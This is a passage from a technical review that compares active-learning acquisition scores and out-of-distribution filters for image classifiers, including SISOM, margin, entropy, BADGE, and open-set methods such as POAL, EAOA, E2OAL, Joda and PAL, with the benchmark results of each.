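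These results also provide little evidence about whether unfamiliarity helps. Gradient discrepancy should rank images much as the predicted-label gradient norm does, and that norm responded to ambiguity in the test example. Khosravani and Zilles did not test margin, energy or Mahalanobis distance, and entropy was the only score they tested that is based on probabilities alone.

### SISOM: one score for detection and labelling

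Schmidt and colleagues built their score, SISOM, to do both jobs. Its ratio of distances is the last of four steps:

1. Join the outputs of several layers into one long feature vector.
2. Compute how strongly each feature pushes the prediction away from equal probabilities for all classes. This is a gradient with the same uniform target as in the uniform-target gradient norm, but with respect to the features instead of the weights.
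3. Multiply each feature by its gradient and squeeze the product into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function.
4. Divide the distance to the nearest labelled example of the predicted class by the distance to the nearest one of any other class. Call the ratio r, and label the images with the largest r.

A second version, SISOMe, adds energy. It first computes r for every labelled image and takes the average, r_avg. This is close to 0 when the classes form tight, separate groups and close to 1 when they overlap. The score is

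min(r_avg, 1) × E + max(1 − r_avg, 0) × r,

so energy takes over where distances are unreliable.

The ratio mostly measures how close an image is to a border. If the labelled set holds one image at each class mean of the test example, and the plain features are used without steps 1 to 3, the ratios of A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 0.93 and 0.55, so the labelling order is B, C, D, A. An image ten times as far from the origin as D, in the same direction, would score 0.95, still less than B.

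Energy can dominate the mixture even when its weight is small. With r_avg at 0.25, about its value on CIFAR-10, the four combined scores are −1.0, 0.32, 0.42 and −2.6. The order is C, B, A, D, the same as with energy alone, because the energies of these points span 11 units and the ratios span only one.

Schmidt and colleagues also tested existing detection methods on labelling, and labelling methods on detection. Neuron activation coverage (NAC), a detector that estimates how usual each neuron's behaviour is among ID data, was one of the best detectors on CIFAR-10 but did no better than random at choosing which of the dataset's images to label. It also chose labels poorly on house numbers. Core-set selection, a labelling method, was a weak detector on CIFAR-100. Schmidt and colleagues stress that labelling needs variety within a batch, but this can't fully explain NAC's failure, because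 SISOM also just takes the highest-scoring images.

The labelling experiments used a ResNet-18 and added 1,000 labels per round on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and 5,000 on CIFAR-100. SISOM led for most rounds on CIFAR-10 and finished narrowly first on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, methods that select for variety led early, and SISOM overtook them only in the last rounds. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the classes were poorly separated in feature space at first. If so, the score works worst when few images are labelled. The comparison included BADGE, core-set selection and two methods that train an extra network, but not margin or entropy.

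For detection, the table gives the AUROC in percent, first for OOD images that resemble the training data and then for very different ones:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISOM | 91.4 / 94.5 | 79.4 / 77.9 | 77.3 / 88.0 |
| SISOMe | 91.8 / 94.7 | 81.0 / 79.8 | 78.6 / 89.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 76.0 / 89.5 |
| NAC | 90.9 / 94.6 | 72.0 / 86.6 | 71.7 / 94.7 |

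SISOM's ratio clearly beat energy on CIFAR-10 but lost to it on CIFAR-100, where the classes overlap more. In most columns, the mixture roughly matched or beat the better of the two. On CIFAR-100, however, Schmidt and colleagues set the weight of energy to 0.8 after trying several values, instead of using r_avg, and the mixture scored almost the same as energy alone. They claim first place in two of the three benchmarks in the preprint, but in the journal version they claim first place in one and a top-three place in the other two, for OOD images similar to the training data.

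The steepness of the sigmoid in each layer is also a setting, and the CIFAR-10 experiments used different values for labelling and for detection, so the score is not quite the same for the two tasks. Choosing the steepness that minimises r_avg needs no extra labels. It raised the AUROC for similar OOD images from 75.9% to 79.6% on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 91.3% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10.

### Surprise scores and simple confidence

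SISOM's ratio comes from an older method for testing software that contains neural networks, in which researchers look for "surprising" inputs, whose activations differ from those of the training data. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared 39 ways of ranking inputs, including surprise scores, margin, least confidence and entropy. The study is dated, since its CIFAR-10 networks were only 69% accurate and it predates most work on labelling with large pretrained models. But Weiss and Tonella trained 100 networks for each dataset, far more than most labelling studies use.

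One of the surprise scores is a Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class, with a separate covariance for each class. Another is the original distance ratio, which has a different denominator from SISOM's: the distance from the nearest labelled example of the predicted class to the nearest example of another class. The new image's position therefore affects only the numerator. With one labelled image at each class mean, the denominator is 3.46 for all four test points and the ratios are 0, 0.50, 0.55 and 1.15. D ranks first, as it does with Mahalanobis distance, whereas SISOM's ratio selects B.

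Weiss and Tonella used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, with every class known. They split each test set in two, added examples chosen from one part to the training data, retrained once and measured accuracy on the other part. They did this for ordinary data and for a mixture of ordinary and corrupted data. The corrupted images had noise or blur, and the corrupted reviews had typing errors or wrong words.

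On ordinary data, no score in the table below beat random choice by more than 0.3 percentage points. The table gives the results for the mixtures, in percentage points. The first row shows how much random choice improved on the original network, and the other rows show each score's further gain over random choice.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, gain over no new labels | 1.84 | 3.03 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
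| Margin | 1.02 | 1.16 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Least confidence | 0.90 | 1.44 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 1.37 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Distance ratio | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Mahalanobis distance was clearly worse than margin on digits and clothing, and close to it on CIFAR-10. It was ahead on reviews, but that lead means little because randomness in retraining moves the averages by up to about 0.1 points, even over 100 networks. The reviews have only two classes, so margin, least confidence and entropy must rank them identically, yet in the table their gains range from 0.31 to 0.38 on the mixture and from 0.18 to 0.29 on ordinary reviews.

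Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant differences among the scores based on softmax probabilities, or between those scores and the distance ratio. Their Mahalanobis distance also used covariances from the full training sets, which a labelling loop can't provide.

The scores differed much more in how well they found mistakes. Weiss and Tonella measured how early misclassified images appeared in each ranking, on a scale where random order gives about 50%. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, margin scored 70.6%, the distance ratio 61.2% and Mahalanobis distance 56.1%. Margin was the best at finding mistakes, but labelling the images it selected made the classifier hardly more accurate than labelling random ones.

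### When margin beats random choice

*LabelBench* is a larger test of margin, with modern pretrained networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LabelBench*, fine-tuned CLIP and a similar image model, CoCa, on five datasets. They also used semi-supervised training, which learns from the unlabelled images too, for example by treating the classifier's confident predictions as labels. On the four datasets where the classes are roughly equally common, margin was among the best methods. The table gives their ImageNet results with CLIP and 400,000 labels, in percent:

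| Method | Test accuracy | Pool accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| Margin | 77.4 | 90.0 |
| BADGE | 77.2 | 89.1 |
| Entropy | 77.1 | 89.6 |
| Random | 76.1 | 83.4 |
| Core-set | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Margin gained 1.3 points over random choice on new images and 6.7 points on the pool. Pool accuracy counts human labels as correct and uses the classifier's predictions for the rest. People had labelled roughly 31% of ImageNet's 1.28 million or so training images, which implies that the classifier was about 85% accurate on the remaining images after margin sampling and 76% after random choice. Part of that difference arises because margin sends the difficult images to people and leaves the easy ones to the classifier. This is a real saving if the purpose is to label a whole collection, but accuracy on new images, in the first column, is the relevant measure if the purpose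 is to classify new images.

Margin did less well when class sizes were unequal. GALAXY, the method designed for rare classes, had a clear advantage on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.

Other benchmarks agree with *LabelBench*. *Benchmarking Multi-Domain Active Learning on Image Classification* (2023) reports that most existing benchmarks had found margin strong and often the best, and so uses it as the reference method. More recent results for ImageNet are less favourable to margin. *Budgeted Subset Selection with a Transferable Learned Value Model* (2026) trains a simple classifier on frozen features from DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels, with budgets from one to 400 labels per class. BADGE reached 60.4% and margin 59.1%, against 58.8% for random choice and 53.6% for entropy. On a reduced pool, entropy, least confidence and core-set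 selection were worse than random choice at every budget.

Entropy did five points worse than random choice, so a score that beats entropy in Khosravani and Zilles's comparison may still be no better than margin or random choice. Entropy probably did less harm on their datasets, which have far fewer classes than ImageNet, but it was still one of the two weakest methods they compared.

A baseline in the same paper, which draws an equal number of random images from each class, reached 62.4%, more than BADGE. It is impractical because it requires knowing each image's class before labelling, but its result suggests that covering the classes evenly can matter more than finding uncertain images. The paper's own method, which learns to predict how valuable a set of images will be, reached about 64.9%.

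All of these datasets contain mostly clear images, unlike Dirty-MNIST, where entropy did badly.

### Label budget, pretraining and semi-supervised training

Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, systematically varied the conditions of the loop. They compared BADGE, BALD, entropy and core-set selection with random choice, but did not test margin. The datasets were CIFAR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, CIFAR-100, photographs of skin lesions and traffic-camera images. For most datasets, the first batch and each later one held 5, 25 or 100 labels per class.

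BADGE was never worse than random choice in these settings. The other methods sometimes were, and it was hard to predict when. Entropy did worse than random choice on the traffic images with ordinary training, and BALD did so after pretraining. Neither dataset in this final check had been used to choose the experimental settings. The risk is greatest with few labels, when the classifier's probabilities are least reliable. Lüth and colleagues found such failures less often than earlier studies had, and attribute this to careful tuning of the classifier.

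After pretraining on CIFAR-100, BALD was worse than random choice with large batches and about equal to it with small ones. Batch size made little difference for the other methods.

Gains over random choice were generally larger when classes were unequal in size, even with few labels. A random batch from such a pool repeats the common classes, which leaves more room for a method to improve on it. Training the classifier well reduced that room. Lüth and colleagues got about 44% accuracy from 200 labels, where an earlier study had needed 1,000. Their tuning relies on a labelled validation set five times the size of the first batch. With ten classes and five labels per class, the first batch has 50 labels and the validation set needs another 250. They concede that this is more than a practitioner would want to label.

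Pretraining on the unlabelled images raised accuracy in every experiment but reduced active learning's lead over random choice. Semi-supervised training also reduced the lead. It helped considerably only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kind of data it was developed for, and took about 80 times as long as ordinary training.

*LabelBench* seems to contradict this. Zhang and colleagues report saving the most labels when they combined active learning with pretraining and semi-supervised training. On CIFAR-10, the combination needed about a quarter as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy, whereas earlier studies had cut the number by less than half.

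The two findings are compatible because one measures accuracy gained and the other measures labels saved. Near the top of a learning curve, thousands of extra labels may add only a few tenths of a point. Random choice with 10,000 CIFAR-10 labels gave 97.75% accuracy, which left at most 2.25 points to gain, but a method that reached 97.75% sooner could save thousands of labels. Zhang and colleagues also observe that active learning improves accuracy less when it is combined with semi-supervised training. The networks differed too. Lüth and colleagues pretrained a small ResNet-18 on each pool, while CLIP had already learned from an enormous collection of images and captions.

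The choice of semi-supervised method affected the number of labels needed more than the choice of acquisition score did, but the scores ranked in roughly the same order under each method. A team could therefore improve the method and the score separately.

Experimental noise is a problem in most of these comparisons. *LabelBench* averages its ImageNet results over two runs, and Lüth and colleagues use three. In *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) used 50 runs per experiment on images, text and tabular data, and found that the best method differed between the three kinds of data. Good results on images are therefore weak evidence that a method will work well on text. Practitioners also can't just try several methods on a new dataset, because every trial needs its own labels.

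### Computing cost

Khosravani and Zilles timed one round of selection for a pool of 25,000 images and a batch of 500, leaving out the training:

| Method | Seconds per round |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.1 |
| Gradient discrepancy | 2.4 |
| BADGE | 3.1 |
| Core-set | 3.5 |

The differences in computing time hardly matter next to the time spent labeling. If a person needs five seconds per image, labeling 500 images takes 42 minutes. Margin should take about as long to compute as entropy.

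Core-set selection slows down as labelling proceeds, because it compares each pool image with the labelled images and with those already in the batch. BADGE's vectors grow with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and 512 features, each has 512,000 entries, and storing them for all of ImageNet would take about 2.6 terabytes. But each vector is the outer product of two short lists, the 1,000 differences between probabilities and target and the 512 features. The dot product of two such vectors is the dot product of their first lists times that of their second, so a program can compute every distance BADGE needs from 1,512 numbers per image.

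Distances to labelled images can be slow to compute when the labelled set is large. In Weiss and Tonella's tests on handwritten digits, ranking a test set took about one second with margin, 60 seconds with Mahalanobis distance and almost 18 minutes with the distance ratio, which compares each image with the training examples one by one. A labelling loop with a few hundred labels would need far fewer comparisons.

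Retraining usually takes much more computing time than scoring. Zhang and colleagues estimated the time needed for 12 ImageNet runs, each with 20 rounds of 30,000 labels. Fine-tuning CLIP in every round would take 2,000 GPU hours. Retraining only a small network on frozen CLIP features, then fine-tuning CLIP once at the end, would take 162. With margin, the faster procedure lowered test accuracy from 77.4% to 77.2% and pool accuracy from 90.0% to 88.8%.

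Some of the saving can be used for smaller batches. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reduced the batch from 1,000 images to 200 and needed only 2,750 labels to match the accuracy of 10,000 labels on randomly chosen images. They needed about as many when they fine-tuned the whole model every round.

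## Evidence from pools that contain irrelevant images

A pool scraped from the internet usually contains images that belong to no class of interest. If the aim is to tell mammals apart, labelling a picture of a table is mostly wasted effort, because the labeller only marks it as irrelevant and many methods then leave it out of the classifier's training. OOD scores are therefore used here to select familiar images, whereas a search for new classes uses them to select unfamiliar ones.

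### Purity and informativeness

Purity is the share of chosen images that belong to the classes of interest. Informativeness is how much the labels of those images improve the classifier. The two conflict because classifiers tend to be unsure about irrelevant images, so a batch of the images the classifier is least sure about contains many irrelevant ones. The most familiar images are nearly all relevant, but the classifier already gets most of them right.

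Suppose a batch has 100 labels, and a label helps only if the image is relevant and the classifier currently gets it wrong. The numbers might look like this:

| Images chosen | Relevant | Relevant and misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous | 20 | 12 |
| Most familiar | 95 | 5 |
| Most ambiguous among the familiar | 60 | 24 |

The last batch has twice as many useful labels as the first, even though 40 of its labels go to irrelevant images. In a pool with few irrelevant images, the 100 most ambiguous images might include 90 relevant ones. If the classifier got 54 of those wrong, filtering would cut the useful labels by more than half.

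MQ-Net, a 2022 method, trains a small network to balance a purity score against an informativeness score. Most later methods filter first and then choose among the remaining images, so the images they select depend on the filter. If the filter removes one of the four test points, Mahalanobis distance removes D, and entropy would then select C. Energy removes C instead, and entropy would then select B.

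### Mahalanobis distance and entropy

POAL, the method of Zhan and colleagues, looks for batches that do well on both familiarity and entropy:

1. Train the classifier on the relevant labelled images. Compute every pool image's entropy and its familiarity, which is the Mahalanobis distance with the sign reversed.
2. Draw a random batch of b images, and add up their entropies and their familiarities.
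3. Discard the batch if an earlier one is better on one total and at least as good on the other. Otherwise keep it, and discard any earlier batches that it beats in the same way.
4. Repeat until the set of kept batches hardly changes. Label the batch that shares the most images with the others.

This selection rule is known as Pareto optimization. It needs no weight between the two scores.

For large pools, Zhan and colleagues first apply the same rule to single images. They keep the images that no other image beats, then repeat this on the rest until they have at least 6b images. Among the four test points, D drops out because the other three are both more familiar and more ambiguous. A stays because no other point is more familiar, although the classifier already gets it right.

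Most of the selection probably happens when the pool is reduced, and the random search adds little afterward. With 3,000 images left and batches of 500, the average entropy of a random batch typically differs from the average of all 3,000 by only about 4% of the standard deviation between images.

Zhan and colleagues used a small artificial problem with two classes to show why neither entropy nor Mahalanobis distance works alone. Selecting by entropy kept picking irrelevant points until none of the 210 were left, and it did worse than random selection. Selecting by Mahalanobis distance picked the relevant points first, but these were easy ones far from the border between the classes. The distance also separated relevant from irrelevant examples less well on real data, where the two overlapped more.

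In POAL's image experiments, 40% or 60% of the classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were irrelevant. On CIFAR-10, POAL's curve of accuracy against number of labels was higher than those of entropy, BADGE and random choice. The area under POAL's curve was 0.762 with 40% irrelevant classes and 0.840 with 60%, compared with 0.754 and 0.819 for an earlier method that needs two extra pretrained networks. POAL, from 2022, is now mainly of historical interest, but its experiments are the clearest test of Mahalanobis distance as a purity score.

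### Energy as a filter

EAOA, the 2025 method of Zong and Huang, measures unfamiliarity by the energy difference described earlier, which comes from a second network. Because this network learns from few labels, they add an estimate based on neighbours. For each labelled image, they find the 250 nearest pool images in feature space. A pool image counts as familiar if most of the labelled images that have it among their 250 nearest are relevant. They convert both estimates to probabilities and multiply them.

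EAOA then keeps the k × b images with the lowest unfamiliarity and labels the b most ambiguous of these. k starts at 5. It rises by one if the last batch's purity was more than five points above a target of 60%, and falls by one if it was more than five points below. In Zong and Huang's tests, choosing by ambiguity alone did poorly, and adding the unfamiliarity filter improved accuracy significantly. Targets between 40% and 80% gave similar results.

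### The logit margin

Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Unknowns*, replace the second network with a second final layer. Their method, E2OAL, has four steps:

1. Group the labelled images, including the irrelevant ones, by their features in a frozen pretrained network. Choose the number of groups that best reproduces the known classes, and treat the groups of irrelevant images as extra classes.
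2. Train one network with two final layers. The first covers only the known classes, and the second also covers the extra ones.
3. Subtract the largest logit of any extra class from the largest logit of any known class, both taken from the second layer. This is the purity score. Keep enough of the highest-scoring images to reach an estimated purity of 60%.
4. Among these, label images whose probabilities in the first layer are neither nearly equal nor nearly certain.

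The purity score is a margin between known and irrelevant classes, whereas ordinary margin compares the two most likely classes, whatever they are. Because it is a difference between logits, the purity score also avoids energy's arbitrary offset.

The score in step 4 multiplies the distance from equal probabilities by the distance from complete certainty, so it is zero at both extremes. Among the four test points, B scores almost 30 times as high as C, although C has the highest entropy. Low scores near equal probabilities reduce the risk of choosing images about which the network has learned almost nothing.

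Zong and colleagues compared the methods using a ResNet-50 and ten rounds of 1,500 labels. The table gives the final accuracy in percent. "Selection only" means that the final classifier was not trained on the irrelevant images. Accuracy falls from left to right within each dataset because the classifier has more known classes to tell apart.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 80% of classes irrelevant | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100, 60% | Tiny ImageNet, 90% | Tiny ImageNet, 80% |
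|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.5 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 47.9 | 43.3 |
| Least confidence | 95.7 | 83.6 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 35.4 |
| BADGE | 95.0 | 87.1 | 64.0 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 46.2 |
| MQ-Net | 95.1 | 87.4 | 63.7 | 55.4 | – | – |
| EAOA | 97.2 | 93.1 | 74.6 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 53.3 |
| E2OAL, selection only | 97.3 | 93.1 | 75.9 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 54.7 |
| E2OAL | 98.8 | 95.7 | 82.2 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 57.1 |

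Least confidence was worse than random choice in every column but the first. E2OAL's way of choosing images improved on EAOA by at most 1.9 points. Training on the irrelevant images added another 1.4 to 6.3 points, which was the larger gain in every column.

The final accuracy reflects purity more than informativeness because the budgets are large. With 20 known classes in CIFAR-100, the pool holds 9,200 relevant images, and the ten rounds use 15,000 labels. Random choice would find about 2,800 of the relevant images, while E2OAL's purity score, used alone, found 7,934. A method that finds nearly all the relevant images can gain little from choosing the most informative ones.

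An experiment with 30 known classes supports the same conclusion. Choosing by purity alone gave 72.0% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for the full method and 68.2% for informativeness alone. Smaller budgets would test informativeness better. On Tiny ImageNet, however, where the networks were less accurate, the full method reached 64.0% and purity alone reached 61.9%.

### Filtering irrelevant images while looking for new classes

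Some pools contain both irrelevant images and new classes that people want to discover. A car's cameras might record a carriage, which is a new class worth learning, and off-road scenes, which are irrelevant to a system meant for roads. Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Filtering and Data Discovery Active Learning*, developed a method called Joda for this case:

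1. Train one network on the relevant labelled images. For labelled images marked irrelevant, add a loss that pushes the probabilities towards being equal for all classes.
2. Compute the energy of the labelled images, and find the threshold that best separates the relevant from the irrelevant ones. Remove all pool images with higher energy.
3. Score the rest with SISOMe, the mixture of energy and distance ratio described earlier. Raise the score of images whose predicted class has few labels, and label the highest-scoring images.

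Joda skips the filter in the first round if nobody has marked any images as irrelevant. High energy removes an image in step 2 but raises its score in step 3, so the method tends to choose images with energy just below the filter's threshold. This assumes that new classes look more like the known ones than irrelevant images do.

Schmidt and colleagues built their experiments to satisfy the assumption that irrelevant images resemble the known classes less than useful new classes do. They divided CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet into known classes and classes to discover, and used random noise, handwritten digits, photographs of places or other ImageNet classes as the irrelevant images. In a real pool, an irrelevant class may resemble the known classes more than a useful new class does. The energy threshold would then remove useful images and keep irrelevant ones, unless the network learned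 the difference from the labelled irrelevant examples.

Joda had the highest accuracy in all but one of the main dataset combinations, where it came second. In most of them its purity was close to 100%, and it also found the new classes fastest. Entropy did fairly well when the irrelevant images were noise but fell behind when they were photographs. The paper shows these comparisons as curves, without giving the numbers. Joda kept its lead when Schmidt and colleagues varied the share of irrelevant images.

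### Training on the irrelevant images

Filtering is based on the assumption that a label on an irrelevant image is wasted. Stojnić, Laskar and Tolias (2024) instead train the classifier to recognise irrelevant images as one extra class, in *Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning*.

Adding a class for irrelevant images to the classifier can make a separate filter unnecessary. Suppose a classifier with three known classes gives an irrelevant image probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The entropy is 1.10, about the maximum for three classes, so entropy sampling would select the image. A classifier with the extra class might give that class 0.97 and each known class 0.01. The entropy would then be 0.17, and the image would rank lower.

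Their procedure starts by pretraining a network on all the images without labels. Each round then has three steps:

1. Train five copies of the network on the labelled images, including the extra class.
2. Average the five networks' predictions to guess a label for every pool image, and continue training on the guesses, giving more weight to the confident ones.
3. Score each image by the share of networks that disagree with the averaged prediction, and label the images with the most disagreement.

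An optional filter removes images that the five networks together predict to be irrelevant. The final classifier uses only one network at test time, so it needs no extra compute.

Stojnić and colleagues tested the filter on ImageNet, with 25 relevant animal classes and a pool in which 80% of the images were irrelevant. Filtering greatly improved random choice and entropy but made almost no difference to disagreement. After filtering, entropy was among the best scores. Leaving the extra class out of training lowered accuracy considerably.

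They explain that the relevant classes resemble one another more than they resemble the irrelevant images, so the networks disagree mostly about relevant images. They add that the networks might disagree more about irrelevant images if the relevant classes were as different as cats, ships and trees.

The table gives accuracy in percent after ten rounds of 500 labels, as reported in the 2023 preprint of the same paper. LfOSA is an earlier method that labels the images most likely to be relevant. The last two columns are for Stojnić and colleagues' method with the filter, first without and then with the guessed labels.

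| Irrelevant share of pool | Random | BADGE | MQ-Net | LfOSA | Labelled images only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.5 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 72.2 |
| 20% | 64.3 | 63.8 | 62.4 | 62.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| 50% | 61.3 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 61.9 | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| 80% | 53.3 | 55.1 | 54.5 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| 90% | 51.7 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 65.2 |

LfOSA was worse than random choice when up to 20% of the pool was irrelevant, about equal at 50%, and six to seven points better at 80% and 90%. Selecting for purity alone is therefore worthwhile only when most of the pool is irrelevant. Accuracy typically varied by one to three points between runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. The networks were small ResNet-18s and the results are old, but no newer study covers such a wide range of proportions of irrelevant images.

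### Labelling irrelevant images on purpose

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Out-of-Distribution Data Are Harmful to Open-Set Active Learning*, choose some images because they look irrelevant. Their method, PAL, trains a detector with one yes-or-no classifier per known class. PAL combines the detector's confidence with a learned weight for each pool image. The weight is larger if training on that image helps the classifier on the labelled images. In the first round, 1,200 of the 1,500 labels go to the images that look least relevant, but in later rounds only 50 do. The images labelled irrelevant train the detector, which then finds relevant images more accurately.

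With 80% of classes irrelevant, the ninth-round accuracies in percent were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.4 | 56.7 | 39.2 |
| Entropy | 97.5 | 55.3 | 41.1 |
| LfOSA | 98.3 | 66.1 | 47.9 |
| PAL | 98.7 | 69.4 | 52.1 |

Despite its first round, PAL used fewer labels on irrelevant images overall than LfOSA did (40.3% versus 52.2% on CIFAR-10). Replacing the detector's confidence with an energy score lowered PAL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.4% to 66.2%, about the same accuracy as LfOSA.

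These results don't show that people should seek out irrelevant images. In a pool that is 80% irrelevant, a random batch of 1,500 contains about 1,200 irrelevant images, so PAL's first batch has roughly the mixture that random choice would give. Yang and colleagues also prove a smaller error bound for PAL's detector than for a detector trained only on images that look relevant. But the proof assumes that PAL has more training images, whereas in the experiments every method labels the same number.

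### When filtering is worthwhile

Filtering is worthwhile when irrelevant images are common and their labels teach the classifier little. The 100-label example shows how the two conditions interact. Let v be the value of an irrelevant label, as a fraction of the value of a useful one. The unfiltered batch has 12 useful labels and 80 irrelevant ones, and the filtered batch has 24 and 40. Their values are

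12 + 80v and 24 + 40v,

which are equal when v = 0.3. Below that, filtering is better. If more of the ambiguous images were relevant, filtering would stop being worthwhile at a smaller v.

Nobody has measured v directly, but experiments suggest that it depends on how the classifier uses the labels. Zong and colleagues compared three ways of treating irrelevant images: ignoring them, training on them as one class, and training on their true classes. Training on the true classes always worked best. Training on a single class usually helped, but sometimes did worse than ignoring the images. Since labellers don't provide the true classes, E2OAL estimates them by grouping the images. In the experiment with 30 known classes in CIFAR-100, merging all the groups into one lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 70.7%.

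Irrelevant labels probably also become less useful as they accumulate. The first few hundred images of tables and bees may teach a network to recognise most of the irrelevant images in the pool, and the next thousand may add little. This supports PAL's decision to label most of its irrelevant images early. It also suggests that irrelevant labels are less useful when every irrelevant image in the pool is of a different kind, because what the network learns from one may not help with the next.

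Zong and colleagues' results conflict with the finding that filtering is unnecessary. Even with training on the irrelevant images, E2OAL scored lower when it chose images by informativeness alone than with the full method, by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, 3.9 on CIFAR-100 and 6.4 on Tiny ImageNet. One likely reason is that its informativeness score comes from the final layer that covers only the known classes, which can't confidently label an irrelevant image "none of these". Stojnić and colleagues' networks can, but they still needed the filter when they chose by entropy. Disagreement among several networks is the only score with good evidence that a filter can be left out.

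A labelling team can estimate the share of irrelevant images in the pool by drawing its first batch at random. If 400 of 500 images are irrelevant, the estimate is 80%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The share can rise as the loop removes relevant images from the pool. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with 20 known classes, a method that found 7,934 relevant images would raise it from 81% to about 96% by the last round. A filter that was optional at the start can therefore become necessary later.
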